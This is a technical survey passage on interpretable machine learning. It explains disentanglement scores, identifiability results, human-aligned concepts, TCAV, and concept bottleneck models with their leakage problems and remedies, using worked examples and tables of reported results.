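Real factors often occur together, so statistical independence is a poor way to define them. For example, sports cars are red more often than vans are, but repainting a car doesn't alter its body. Marconato and colleagues therefore use an intervention-based definition that Raphael Suter and colleagues proposed in 2019. An intervention, written $do(G_i \leftarrow g_i)$, sets the factor $G_i$ to the value $g_i$ regardless of what would normally determine it.

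To test whether a component $M_j$ follows only the factor $G_i$, one sets $G_i$ to some value and leaves the other factors to vary. Then one also sets the others, to values $g_{-i}$, and measures how far the distribution of $M_j$ moves:

$$\mathrm{PIDA} = d\big(p(M_j \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i)),\; p(M_j \mid do(G_i \leftarrow g_i,\, G_{-i} \leftarrow g_{-i}))\big),$$

where $d$ is a measure of the difference between two distributions. The EMPIDA score takes the worst case over the other factors and averages it over the values of $G_i$:

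$$\mathrm{EMPIDA}(G_i, M_j) = \mathbb{E}_{g_i}\Big[\max_{g_{-i}} \mathrm{PIDA}\Big].$$

A representation is disentangled if every component has some factor for which this score is zero. When that factor is held fixed, changing the others does not affect the component.

For example, let colour and size each be 0 or 1 with equal probability, and let $d$ be the difference between means. A component equal to colour scores zero for colour, because size never affects it. A component equal to colour plus size has a mean of 1.5 when colour is set to 1. Setting size to 1 as well moves the mean to 2, and setting size to 0 moves it to 1, so the score for colour is 0.5. The score for size is also 0.5, so fixing either factor still lets the other change the component.

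To compute EMPIDA, you have to know the factors and be able to set them, which is rarely possible outside artificial data. Other measures use statistics on labelled examples instead. The most common one here is the DCI disentanglement score, which is 1 if each component helps to predict only one factor and near 0 if each helps to predict all the factors equally.

### Why unlabelled data can't settle the factors

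Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved that no method can find the factors of arbitrary data from the data alone. The simplest case has two independent factors, $z_1$ and $z_2$, that each follow a standard Gaussian distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. Let $z_1$ be an object's size and $z_2$ its brightness. Rotating these by 45 degrees gives two new quantities:

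$$u = \frac{z_1 + z_2}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad v = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{\sqrt{2}}.$$

$u$ and $v$ each have variance (1 + 1)/2 = 1, and their covariance is (1 − 1)/2 = 0. Zero covariance implies independence for jointly Gaussian variables, so they are also independent standard Gaussians.

There are now two accounts of how the pictures were generated. In the first, each picture is generated from a size and a brightness. In the second, it is generated from $u$, which runs from small and dark to large and bright, and $v$, which runs from small and bright to large and dark. Both accounts produce the same pictures with the same frequencies. A component that follows size is disentangled on the first account, but on the second it mixes two factors, because size equals $(u + v)/\sqrt{2}$.

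The theorem covers any set of two or more independent factors with a probability density, not just Gaussians. For example, one can stretch each of two uniform factors into a Gaussian, rotate the pair, and squeeze the results back into uniform factors. The new factors are mixtures of the original ones but fill the same square of possible values. Rotating the uniform factors directly would turn the square into a diamond, which would make the rotation detectable. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) points out that more data would not help, since even an infinite number of pictures would fit both sets of factors.

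The result doesn't rule out success on real data, which may have structure that a suitable method would favour. To look for signs of such success, Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models, using six variants of the variational autoencoder on seven data sets. They repeated each setting with 50 random seeds, which determine a network's starting point and the chance events in its training. The choice of variant explained only 37% of the variance in disentanglement scores. Adding the strength of the penalty raised this to 59%, and they attributed the rest to the seed.

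In practice, it was hard to tell which runs had succeeded, because quantities that can be computed without labels, such as the error in reconstructing images, were not a reliable guide to disentanglement. Settings chosen by one score on one data set also transferred poorly. On a different score and data set, they did at least as well as a random choice only 54.9% of the time. Some of the models were well disentangled, but finding them required labels, which the method was supposed to make unnecessary.

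### What extra information restores the factors

A model is identifiable if any two versions that fit the data equally well have the same factors, apart from their order and individual scales. Several kinds of information make models identifiable, and the example of size and brightness shows how.

The most direct way to rule out a component that follows $u$ is to label the size of the object in some of the pictures, because that component won't fit the labels. Marconato, Passerini and Teso (2022) note in *GlanceNets* that labelling a small percentage of the examples can be enough.

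Pairs of examples also help to decide between the two accounts. If someone enlarges an object and leaves its brightness alone, one number changes on the first account and two change on the second. A method designed to keep changes sparse, meaning as few as possible, will therefore select size and brightness. Whitney used a related idea on pictures of faces. Each training batch varied only one factor, such as the angle of the head, and the procedure held all but one part of the representation constant across the batch, so the remaining part had to account for every difference between the pictures.

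Some methods use an additional observation that isn't a label for any factor. *Concept Modulation Models* (2026) traces this approach to work by Aapo Hyvärinen and colleagues in 2019 and extends it by examining when the recovered structure also holds for conditions missing from the training data. Suppose we know the hour each picture was taken, and at some hours brightness varies more widely than size. Within those hours $u$ and $v$ are correlated, while size and brightness remain independent, so the two accounts no longer fit equally well.

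Another possibility is to restrict how the factors can produce the data. If they can only mix linearly, this rules out the stretching and squeezing that hid the rotation of the uniform factors, so the diamond shape reveals the rotation. Independent component analysis, an older statistical method, uses this fact. *Statistical and structural identifiability in representation learning* (2026) recommends applying the method to the representations of trained networks. The paper also distinguishes whether repeated training runs give the same representation from whether that representation matches the true factors. Every run could give $u$ and $v$ even if those are not the true factors.

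Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer (2026), in *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises*, use a geometric restriction. Let $f$ be the function that produces a picture from the factors. They require that

$$\left(\frac{\partial f}{\partial z_i}\right)^{\!\top} \frac{\partial f}{\partial z_j} = 0 \quad \text{for } i \neq j,$$

which means that small changes to two different factors move the picture in directions at right angles to each other. They also require every combination of factor values to be possible. Under these conditions and some technical ones, they prove that the factors are identifiable without labels, even if the factors are correlated.

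Their example of a ball on a field shows why they need the second condition. The ball's position can be described by $x$ and $y$, or by its distance and angle from the centre. Both pairs meet the right-angle condition. On a rectangular field every $x$ can occur with every $y$, but the greatest distances occur only towards the corners, so the second condition favours $x$ and $y$. On a round field the condition would count against $x$ and $y$, because the ball can't be as far north and as far east as possible at once. The units therefore depend on the shape of the field, even though a person might describe the ball's position the same way on both fields.

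To test the theory, Simon and colleagues trained 720 models on artificial data with three, six or nine factors. Models without the right-angle constraint fitted the data as well as models with it, but did not recover the factors. Models with the constraint often recovered them almost perfectly, and correlated factors were about as easy to recover as independent ones. The researchers also tested a β-VAE, which is pushed towards right angles because the noise in each component is separate. When they removed this separation, the average DCI score fell from 0.19 to 0.10 on dSprites and from 0.53 to 0.18 on a set of pictures of three-dimensional shapes. This is good evidence about why variational autoencoders sometimes succeed.

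Simon and colleagues' theorem is compatible with the impossibility result, though they present it as a challenge to it. Locatello and colleagues showed that a method needs some assumption about the data, and the right-angle condition is such an assumption. The theorem for independent factors allows at most one Gaussian factor, so it doesn't resolve the case of size and brightness. The 720 models also learned from data built to meet the conditions, and many concepts don't meet them. For example, making a car sportier usually means lowering its body, so "sporty" and "low" change the picture in overlapping ways and can't both be factors in this sense.

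In language models, a good disentanglement score does not guarantee that the components can be changed separately, because the score only describes how components respond when the input changes. In *From Isolation to Entanglement*, Mueller, Lee and colleagues (2025) generated sentences with known voice, tense, sentiment and subject area, then used sparse autoencoders and other methods to look for these four concepts in two small models. Most learned features were informative about only one concept, although each concept was spread over roughly ten features. But when the researchers altered the single best feature for a concept, several other concepts often changed in the model's output too.

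They also found that most methods recovered two concepts less well as the concepts became more correlated in the training sentences. But a sparse autoencoder trained on the differences between paired sentences did about equally well at every level of correlation tested, as the theory behind it predicts.

### From a recovered factor to a readable one

Whitney gives an example in which the true factors would be of little use to a reader even if a method recovered them. The best single factor for predicting share prices might be a blend of news coverage, consumer confidence and the chance that the central bank will raise interest rates. Three separate components would be easier to understand, even if they matched the real variation in prices less closely.

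Marconato and colleagues propose a test of whether a representation is readable, which they describe as transferring names. In the test, a person has one knob for each of their own concepts and a display of the machine's components. When they turn the "colour" knob, the object in the picture changes colour. If they can work out which component responds and how, they can call that component "colour" and rely on the name in an explanation.

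They call a representation aligned with the person's concepts if names transfer in this way. In symbols, each component must have the form

$$M_j = \mu_j\big(G_{\pi(j)},\, N_j\big),$$

where $\pi(j)$ picks out one concept, $N_j$ is noise, and $\mu_j$ is a function that meets two conditions. The first is that no other concept affects $M_j$, which Marconato and colleagues prove is equivalent to disentanglement. The second is that $\mu_j$ is monotonic on average, so that turning the knob in one direction always moves the component in one direction.

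A component can meet the first condition but not the second. For example, two components might depend only on paint colour, which has five values in the order of the spectrum.

| Colour | Component A | Component B |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 4 |
| Orange | 2 | 1 |
| Yellow | 3 | 5 |
| Green | 4 | 2 |
| Blue | 5 | 3 |

Both have a perfect EMPIDA score of zero for colour. Someone who turns the knob slowly from red to blue sees component A rise steadily. Component B falls, jumps up, falls again and rises, so they can't predict its next value. An explanation that a car was labelled "positive" because component B was high would group yellow with red and leave out the orange between them. All the information about colour is there, and with five colours a patient reader could memorize the table, but with 500 shades they could not. (A component that always equals 3 also has a score of zero, and carries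 no information at all.)

A continuous one-to-one function of a single number must either always rise or always fall, so a method that guarantees such functions can't scramble size and will give a readable component for it. Scrambling remains a risk for categories and for networks whose components can change discontinuously.

Most disentanglement scores don't detect scrambling. GlanceNets uses a version of the DCI score that does, because it predicts each factor with a linear formula, which would explain only 1% of the variance in colour from component B. But this score would also penalize a component that follows brightness on a curved scale, even though a person could read it without much trouble. In their later paper, Marconato and colleagues prefer to measure the two conditions separately, using interventions for the first and a rank correlation for the second.

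Components take far fewer examples to name when each one matches a single concept. Ten yes-or-no concepts then take about ten examples, because varying each component once is enough. If the components are an arbitrary one-to-one recoding of the ten concepts, naming them may take up to $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ examples. Some labels are necessary even when the factors are identifiable, because identifiability doesn't fix their order or direction. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) gives a case in which a model's concepts mean the opposite of a person's but fit the data equally well.

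Fokkema, van Erven and Magliacane (2025), in *Sample-efficient Learning of Concepts with Theoretical Guarantees*, first learn the factors from unlabelled data, then use a small labelled set to find which component matches which concept. For each concept, they fit a regression on all the components, with a penalty that favours using only one. They prove that this finds the right match with high probability, given enough labels. The guarantee requires the correlation between any two components to be below about 0.07, which is demanding when factors tend to occur together. However, they report good results in experiments where not all of their assumptions held.

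### Factors that affect each other, and readers who differ

The knobs so far have been independent, but many quantities influence each other. Marconato and colleagues use the example of heated metal, whose temperature affects its colour, so turning the temperature knob also moves the colour knob. A person expects this, and would not accept "temperature" as the name of a component if the colour component did not change with it. But painting the metal should change only the colour component. An aligned representation reproduces both effects because each component follows its own factor.

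The person may be misled if they change the machine's components instead of the metal. Even if each component is correct for every picture, the machine may have no internal link from temperature to colour. Raising its temperature component would then leave its colour component unchanged, and someone who trusted the components' names would wrongly conclude that heating metal does not change its colour.

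Names can also transfer to a group of components when they don't transfer to the individual components. For example, two numbers that give a position as a distance and an angle can share the name "position". This works only if readers think of the components as belonging together, so a pair that mixed nose shape with sky colour would have no usable name.

Finally, a person's concepts may not be factors. The biological processes that make an apple look ripe are among the factors that produced its picture, but most people couldn't name them. In Marconato and colleagues' account, redness didn't cause the apple's appearance, yet everyone understands redness except perhaps a colour-blind reader, who may not be able to see it. A representation can therefore be aligned with one reader and not with another, and recovering the true factors perfectly may help neither.

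Marconato and colleagues don't require perfect alignment. People can communicate even when they mean slightly different things by the same words, and explaining why an apple counts as ripe requires "red" to be aligned but not "blue". It would still be useful to know where the mismatches are. Parisini, Soelistyo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept frustration*, developed a way to detect conflicts between a set of human concepts and a model's representation. They found these conflicts using measures that took the task into account, but not using ordinary measures of distance.

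### Testing components on people

Ross, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Generative Models by Interactive Reconstruction*, gave people a task similar to Marconato and colleagues' game, except that the knobs controlled a model's components. Participants saw a starting picture, a target picture and a slider for each component. Moving a slider immediately changed the starting picture. Participants tried to reach at least 90% agreement with the target, and could give up on a target after 30 seconds.

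The first experiment compared three models with five components each. One used the true factors, one was a variational autoencoder, and one was a plain autoencoder, whose training does not encourage disentanglement. For each data set, 15 people recruited online tried five targets with every model. The Sinelines data set consists of curves that each combine a straight line with a wave.

| Data set | Model | DCI score | Targets matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
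|---|---|---|---|---|
| dSprites | Plain autoencoder | 0.14 | 15% | 6.9 |
| dSprites | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 51% | 6.2 |
| dSprites | True factors | 1.00 | 75% | 4.2 |
| Sinelines | Plain autoencoder | 0.21 | 34% | 5.9 |
| Sinelines | Variational autoencoder | 0.40 | 63% | 4.1 |
| Sinelines | True factors | 1.00 | 83% | 4.0 |

People did better with more disentangled models on both data sets. The two variational autoencoders have the same DCI score, but people found the dSprites model much harder than the Sinelines model. One participant, thinking aloud, noticed that two of the dSprites model's sliders moved the shape diagonally. The model had learned mixtures of horizontal and vertical position, much like the rotated factors in the impossibility result. The Sinelines model had separate sliders for the line's slope and height.

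Even with the true factors, people missed a quarter of the dSprites targets. Some of these misses may be due to the time limit and the difficulty of matching two pictures, so the miss rate is not a reliable measure of how many people failed to understand the components.

A second experiment used handwritten digits, for which nobody knows the true factors. Each model had five components, 15 people tried each one, and the threshold for a match was 75%.

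| Model | Targets matched | Difficulty (1 to 7) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain autoencoder | 38% | 5.6 |
| Variational autoencoder | 40% | 5.9 |
| InfoGAN | 51% | 5.7 |
| β-TCVAE | 62% | 5.0 |
| β-TCVAE trained with digit labels | 73% | 3.4 |

Results from InfoGAN and the β-TCVAE, two methods designed to disentangle the factors by which data vary, suggest that methods developed on artificial data also help people with real data, though the ordinary variational autoencoder was hardly better than the plain autoencoder.

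People could match the targets without understanding anything, by moving each slider until the agreement stopped improving. Some did this with the plain autoencoder, and one said they could hold a conversation while doing it. This strategy would be easiest with a model that can produce only a narrow range of pictures. That probably doesn't explain why people did better with the model with digit labels than with the β-TCVAE without them, because the model with labels rebuilt digits more accurately and so probably had the wider range. Ross and colleagues also excluded participants who matched no digits. This removed the most people from a ten-component version of the plain autoencoder and the fewest from a ten-component version of the model with labels, so the true gap between those two was probably larger than the reported one.

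An easier test gave misleading results. Ross and colleagues showed other participants sample pictures for one component at a time and asked whether its value in a new picture was low, medium or high. On one version of this test with Sinelines, people were right 81% of the time with the plain autoencoder and only 65% with the true factors. Participants in the think-aloud sessions said they just matched pictures by eye. A component can therefore seem understandable from example pictures even when nobody could say what it does.

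Ten students also worked on the digits while thinking aloud, and could write a name beside each slider. Only 20% of those who used the plain autoencoder named any given component, while everyone named at least one in each of the two β-TCVAEs. But the names often differed. For one component of the model with labels, people wrote "curve", "TB Skew" and "up down bias". One participant felt they could tell what some sliders did, but said there was "not an agreed upon word for it".

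People named the digit selector more consistently than any other component, calling it "number", "digit" or "class". All ten students mentioned how much it helped to choose the number. The selector was also the only component that the model had learned from human-supplied labels.

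## How are concepts that people name in advance tied to a network?

People can start by listing the concepts they care about, such as stripes or bone spurs, instead of naming a model's components after training. They gather examples of each concept, then either look for the concepts in an existing network or train a new one that has to use them.

### Finding a concept's direction in a trained network

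*Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution* (Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues, 2017) introduced testing with concept activation vectors (TCAV), a method for existing networks. An analyst takes five steps to find out whether an image classifier relies on stripes to recognise zebras.

1. Collect pictures of striped things and a second set of random pictures. In one of Kim and colleagues' tests, 30 pictures of each concept were enough.
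2. Run both sets through the network and record the activations at one layer.
3. Train a linear classifier to separate the two sets of activations. Its boundary is flat, and the vector of length 1 at right angles to it, pointing towards the striped examples, is the concept activation vector $v$.
4. For each zebra picture, calculate how fast the zebra score changes as the activation moves along $v$.
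5. Count the fraction of zebra pictures for which the score rises.

Let $a(x)$ be the activation for picture $x$, and let $h_k$ be the rest of the network, which turns the activation into a score for class $k$. The sensitivity in step 4 is

$$S(x) = \nabla h_k\big(a(x)\big) \cdot v,$$

and the TCAV score in step 5 is

$$\mathrm{TCAV} = \frac{|\{x \in X_k : S(x) > 0\}|}{|X_k|},$$

where $X_k$ is the set of pictures of class $k$. If the direction is (0.6, 0.8) and the gradient for one zebra picture is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 2 × 0.6 − 1 × 0.8 = 0.4, so more stripes would raise the zebra score. If the same is true of 80 zebra pictures out of 100, the TCAV score is 0.8. The score counts only signs, so a concept that raised every zebra score by a tiny amount would get a perfect 1.

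Even a random set of pictures produces some direction. Kim and colleagues therefore repeat the procedure, typically 500 times, with different random pictures in the second set, and keep a concept only if its TCAV scores differ reliably from 0.5. In one layer, this test removed a high score for "dotted" in zebra pictures.

Tests with TCAV confirmed that two widely used networks relied on red to recognize fire engines and on stripes to recognize zebras. They also showed that the concept "female" was highly relevant to aprons, although gender was not one of the classes the networks had learned. In a network that grades diabetic eye disease, a type of aneurysm typical of moderate disease had a fairly high score for mild disease. Consistent with this, the network often graded mild cases as moderate. A doctor who saw this result said she would like to tell the network to give the aneurysms less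 weight, but TCAV only measures sensitivity and cannot change it.

Kim and colleagues also checked their concept scores in the experiment with captioned cabs and cucumbers. The scores closely followed how well each network classified pictures without captions, which is good evidence that they measured what they were meant to measure. But the people in that experiment saw only saliency maps, and their paper reports no test of people using concept scores. The near-perfect results that Yeh and colleagues describe for such a test therefore need another source.

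TCAV gives one score for a whole class. *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (De Santis, Tong and colleagues, 2026) describes a 2025 extension, Visual-TCAV, that also gives attributions for single pictures and a map of where in each picture the network recognises the concept. For language models, *Concept Component Analysis* (2026) gives a theoretical reason why linear classifiers can find concepts. It treats a concept as a hidden variable with a fixed set of values, such as past and present tense, and shows that training on next-word prediction produces activations that are approximately a linear mixture of the log-probabilities of those values.

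### How much depends on the examples

Two people who collect different pictures of the same concept may get different directions. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) measured how much the results differ. They explained a single network, which recognises 365 kinds of scene, using two collections of photographs in which people had labelled the objects and their parts. ADE20k has 19,733 photographs and Pascal has 10,103. Since the network was the same, the explanations should have been similar.

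They first used NetDissect, which labels a neuron with a concept that strongly activates it. Of 123 neurons, 60 received very different labels from the two collections. One was labeled "pool table" with ADE20k and "horse" with Pascal. Polysemantic neurons don't explain most of these differences, because a neuron's score for the other collection's label was usually below the threshold that NetDissect requires.

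Next, they found concept activation vectors for 32 concepts in each collection and compared the two vectors for each concept by cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. The average was about 0.08, so the two directions for a concept were nearly unrelated. Yet both usually ranked a picture with the concept above one without it, 92% of the time on ADE20k and 88% on Pascal.

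Two directions can both detect a concept but disagree about its effect. Suppose two neurons both respond to ceilings. A classifier trained on one collection might use only the first neuron, giving the direction (1, 0), and a classifier trained on the other might use only the second, giving (0, 1). The cosine similarity of these directions is 0. If the score's gradient is (2, −1), the sensitivity is 2 along the first direction and −1 along the second, so one analyst would conclude that ceilings raise the score and the other that they lower it.

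Ramaswamy and colleagues suspect that the disagreements come from differences in what the photographs show. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of the Pascal photographs and 0.5% of the ADE20k photographs. When they used a simpler method that correlates the network's predictions with labelled objects, "dog" was among the most important concepts for cornfields with Pascal but not with ADE20k. They advise choosing photographs that resemble the network's training data, but admit that few large collections have concept labels.

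Another assumption is that the network can recognise the concepts in the explanation. It would be strange to explain a prediction of "bathroom" by the presence of a bathtub if the network recognises bathrooms more reliably than bathtubs. To test this assumption, Ramaswamy and colleagues trained a linear classifier for each concept on the activations of a standard image network. They scored concepts and classes by average precision, adjusted to make rare and common ones comparable. A perfect score is 100%.

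| Data | Concepts (median) | Classes they explain (median) |
|---|---|---|
| Scenes | 7.6% | 37.5% |
| Bird species | 2.3% | 65.9% |

Bathrooms scored 43.3%, higher than the concepts used to explain them, which were toilets (39.9%), showers (18.8%) and bathtubs (11.1%). The explanation may therefore reflect only which objects tend to occur in bathrooms.

The comparison somewhat favours the classes, because the networks were trained in full to recognise them, whereas only a linear classifier was trained to recognise the concepts, using activations learned for another task. The low scores therefore show that bathtubs are hard to detect from this network's activations with a linear classifier, not that they are hard to recognise in general. This is still a serious problem for explaining an existing network, and a reason to train on the concepts from the start.

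### Building the concepts into the network

In a concept bottleneck model, the answer depends on the input only through a list of concept scores. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, revived this older idea for modern networks. One part of the model, $g$, turns the input $x$ into $k$ concept scores. A second part, $f$, sees only those scores and predicts the answer:

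$$\hat{y} = f\big(g(x)\big).$$

Each training example needs a label for the answer, $y$, and one for every concept, $c_1, \dots, c_k$. Koh and colleagues compared three ways of training. In independent training, $g$ learns to predict the concepts, and $f$ separately learns to predict the answer from the true concepts. In sequential training, $g$ learns first, and then $f$ learns from the scores that $g$ produces. In joint training, both learn together by minimizing

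$$\sum_i \Big[ L_Y\big(f(g(x^{(i)})),\, y^{(i)}\big) + \lambda \sum_j L_{C_j}\big(g_j(x^{(i)}),\, c_j^{(i)}\big) \Big],$$

where $L_Y$ measures errors in the answer, $L_{C_j}$ measures errors in concept $j$, and $\lambda$ sets how much the concepts matter.

They tried the three methods on two tasks. One was to grade the severity of arthritis from 0 to 3 in 36,369 knee X-rays, using ten concepts such as bone spurs. The other was to identify 200 bird species in 11,788 photographs, using 112 concepts such as wing colour.

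| Training | X-ray error (grades) | Bird error |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0.435 | 24.0% |
| Sequential | 0.418 | 24.3% |
| Joint | 0.418 | 19.9% |
| Ordinary network, no concepts | 0.441 | 17.5% |

The bottleneck did not hurt performance on the X-rays, but it lowered accuracy on the birds by about 2 to 7 percentage points. The X-ray task is a favourable case, because radiologists use the same concepts to assign the grade. The bottleneck models got about 3% of the bird concepts wrong, compared with 9% for linear classifiers applied to the ordinary network, so training on the concepts made them easier to read from the network.

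### Correcting a concept score

A person who sees that a score is wrong can replace it, and $f$ then recalculates the answer. For example, a radiologist may notice that what the model scored as a bone spur is a flaw in the image. Koh and colleagues simulated such corrections using the true labels. Correcting two of the ten X-ray concepts cut the error from over 0.4 to about 0.3. Independent training did best when they corrected all ten, because $f$ had learned from true values.

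Corrections don't always help. When Koh and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 0.01 on the X-rays, so that the concepts hardly mattered in training, replacing the concept scores with true values slightly increased the error. Their bird results are also optimistic, because the simulation assumed that experts never make mistakes and that all birds of a species have the same attributes. Nor does a correction show how treatment would affect a patient. Correcting the score for swelling may make the predicted grade more accurate even if reducing the swelling would do nothing for the arthritis.

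Concepts tend to occur together, but in the original concept bottleneck model, correcting "black wings" does not change the score for "black tail". Later stochastic bottlenecks model the correlations between concepts with a multivariate normal distribution, so one correction can update several scores. *Post-hoc Stochastic Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) applies this method to already trained networks.

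The main practical obstacle is labeling. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) points out that the original method needs concept labels for every image. Post-hoc bottlenecks avoid this by using concept activation vectors, which require only a few examples of each concept. Label-free bottlenecks get a list of concepts from a language model and use another model to label the images. The lists can be poor. De Santis and colleagues found that concepts generated for photographs of skin lesions included "warm to the touch" and "medical report".

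### Leakage

A concept's score can be accurate and still contain information that has nothing to do with the concept. Suppose a model has to tell crows from blackbirds, which are equally common in its data, and has only one concept, "black wings". Both birds have black wings, so the true concept is useless here, and a model that used only this concept would be right half the time. Now suppose that $g$ produces these scores:

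| Bird | True value of "black wings" | Score from $g$ | Rounded score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crow | 1 | 0.9 | 1 |
| Blackbird | 1 | 0.7 | 1 |

The score is always right when rounded to yes or no, so the concept appears to work perfectly, but information about the species has leaked into the score. This lets $f$ learn the rule "crow if the score is above 0.8" and get every bird right. The explanation would be that the bird is a crow because its wings are black, which is false, because the blackbird's wings are black too.

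If a person sees black wings and corrects the blackbird's score from 0.7 to the true value of 1, the model then labels the bird a crow. Correcting every picture lowers the model's accuracy from 100% to 50%.

Joint training encourages this. With the usual logarithmic loss, scores of 0.9 and 0.7 raise the concept loss by an average of 0.23 over perfect scores, while guessing the species raises the answer loss by 0.69, so leaking gives a lower total loss even with $\lambda = 1$. Sequential training can leak as well, since $g$ may happen to give slightly less confident scores for blackbirds, and $f$ can learn to use the difference.

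A common measure compares how much the score and the true concept reveal about the answer. In the version that *CBM-Bench* (2026) uses, the leakage of concept $i$ is

$$\text{leakage}_i = \frac{\max\{0,\; I(\hat{c}_i; y) - I(c_i; y)\}}{H(y)},$$

where $\hat{c}_i$ is the predicted score, $c_i$ is the true value, $I$ is mutual information (how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another) and $H(y)$ is the total uncertainty about the answer. In the example, $H(y)$ is 1 bit. The score removes all of it and the true value removes none, so the leakage is 1, the maximum. Scores can also leak information about each other. The score for "black wings" might reveal the shape of the beak better than the true wing colour does.

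Leakage can be hard to notice because it may appear only on new data. Marconato and colleagues recount an experiment by Mahinpei and colleagues, who trained a bottleneck for handwritten digits with two concepts, "is a 4" and "is a 5". They used the two scores to predict whether the other digits were odd or even. Neither concept is true of any of these digits, so the correct labels could not help separate odd from even, but predictions from the scores were significantly better than chance.

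*Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) traced concept scores back to the pixels and found that the scores did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. This evidence depends on saliency methods, which are themselves unreliable, but the bird data offer one possible explanation. Koh and colleagues gave every bird of a species the same labels, by majority vote. A network can therefore get "black wings" right even when the wings are out of sight, by recognising the species from the beak and inferring the wing colour from the species.

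### Remedies for leakage

One remedy is to round the scores before passing them to $f$, as in the hard concept bottleneck models that *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) describes. A rounded score that is always right contains the same information as the true concept. Independent training has a similar effect, because $f$ is never trained on scores such as 0.7. Either remedy would stop the leak in the bird example and reduce the accuracy to 50%.

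Marconato and colleagues' GlanceNets instead reject inputs that are unlike the training data. A model trained only on 4s and 5s would reject a 3 or an 8. This addresses the problem in the digit experiment, but not the one with crows and blackbirds, since both birds were in the training data.

A bottleneck can have low leakage and still be untrustworthy. *Measuring What Matters* (2026) tested four designs with one training run each. Two represent each concept with a list of numbers instead of a single score.

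| Design | Leakage about the answer | Leakage about other concepts |
|---|---|---|
| Original bottleneck | 0.052 | 0.012 |
| Concept embedding model | 0.098 | 0.024 |
| Probabilistic bottleneck | 0.108 | 0.041 |
| Energy-based bottleneck | 0.002 | 0.000 |

The two designs with more room for each concept leaked about twice as much information about the answer as the original design. The energy-based model's leakage score was almost zero, but only because the model predicts the answer from the image and not from its concepts.

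Espinosa Zarlenga (2026), in *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models*, argues that the real difficulty is an incomplete list of concepts. A bottleneck without leakage can be accurate only if $I(Y; X \mid C) \approx 0$, meaning that someone who knows the concepts $C$ would learn nothing more about the answer $Y$ from the input $X$. Real lists rarely meet this condition. He proposes to allow leakage but keep it apart from the concepts, so that a correction changes the concept and leaves the extra information intact. To encourage this, he adds a loss that penalizes wrong answers after the model receives the true value of every concept:

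$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[L_Y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big].$$

He tested this on the birds with only 22 concepts. The leaky model had those 22 scores plus 500 unnamed entries that could hold anything. With the extra loss, it identified 73.3% of the birds, against 47.6% for an independently trained bottleneck, and it predicted the concepts about equally well. Corrections also worked better overall. He then listed the five entries with the largest weights in $f$ for each species. On average, the two models shared 4.3 of the five, nearly as many as two training runs of the independent bottleneck did (4.5). Without the extra loss, the leaky model shared only 2.0 with the independent bottleneck.

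This is convincing evidence that leakage need not ruin corrections, but weaker evidence that the explanations are as good. The gain of 26 percentage points comes from information that the 22 concepts do not contain. Even if five named concepts have large weights, 500 smaller weights could contribute more in total. Espinosa Zarlenga replies that any model with an incomplete list of concepts can only partly explain its predictions. That is true of explaining why a bird is a crow. But the leak-free bottleneck, though wrong more often, is better for explaining why the model answered "crow", because its answer depends only on the listed concepts.

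### Random words as concepts

If leakage can make up for missing concepts, it might also make up for meaningless ones. According to De Santis and colleagues, Yan and colleagues found in 2023 that replacing sensible concepts with random words gave similar accuracy when the list was long enough.

This can happen because the scores can preserve the whole activation. Suppose an activation has two entries, $a_1 = 3$ and $a_2 = 1$, and the scores for two random words are "teapot" $= a_1 + a_2 = 4$ and "Tuesday" $= a_1 - a_2 = 2$. Half the sum of the scores is $a_1$ and half their difference is $a_2$, so $f$ can recover the activation and predict as well as the original network. In general, linear scores can preserve everything once there are as many independent scores as entries in the activation. According to De Santis and colleagues, about half as many can be enough in practice. High accuracy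 is therefore not evidence that a bottleneck's concepts mean anything.

Limiting how many concepts contribute to each answer makes it harder to rebuild an activation, which takes many scores at once. An earlier measure counted the non-zero weights for each class. De Santis and colleagues object that limiting this count restricts the whole vocabulary when there are few classes. With three classes and five weights each, a model can use at most 15 concepts, although pineapples may need different concepts when peeled and when growing in a field.

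Their own measure, the Number of Contributing Concepts (NCC), counts concepts for each decision. The contribution $u$ of a concept to a class is its score multiplied by its weight, ignoring the sign. Let $u_{(s),r}^{(i)}$ be the $s$-th largest contribution to class $r$ for image $i$. Then

$$\mathrm{NCC}_\tau = \frac{1}{|D|\,R} \sum_{i=1}^{|D|} \sum_{r=1}^{R} \min\Big\{\kappa : \sum_{s=1}^{\kappa} u_{(s),r}^{(i)} \ge \tau \sum_{s=1}^{K} u_{(s),r}^{(i)}\Big\},$$

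where $|D|$ is the number of images, $R$ the number of classes and $K$ the number of concepts. They set $\tau$ to 0.95. If five concepts contribute 6, 3, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, the total is 10. The largest two make 9, which falls short of 9.5, and the third brings the sum to 9.6, so the count for this decision is 3.

De Santis and colleagues tested random words at different levels of NCC on the bird photographs. With random words and an NCC of only about 1.5, one earlier method came close to the original network's accuracy. This happened because its labelling assigned each concept to certain species and looked for it only in pictures of those species, so learning "teapot" amounted to learning the species. An explanation can therefore use few concepts even when those concepts are meaningless.

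When they labelled every picture for every concept, random words did much worse, and real concepts had a small advantage at low NCCs. The advantage was larger for De Santis and colleagues' own model, which extracts concepts from the network with a sparse autoencoder and names them with a language model. But even in that model, random words did about as well as real concepts at an NCC of 10 or more. The following table gives accuracy at an NCC of 5, which allows about five concepts per decision.

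| Model | Birds | ImageNet (1,000 classes) |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 76.7% | 76.2% |
| Concepts from the network itself | 73.7% | 72.2% |
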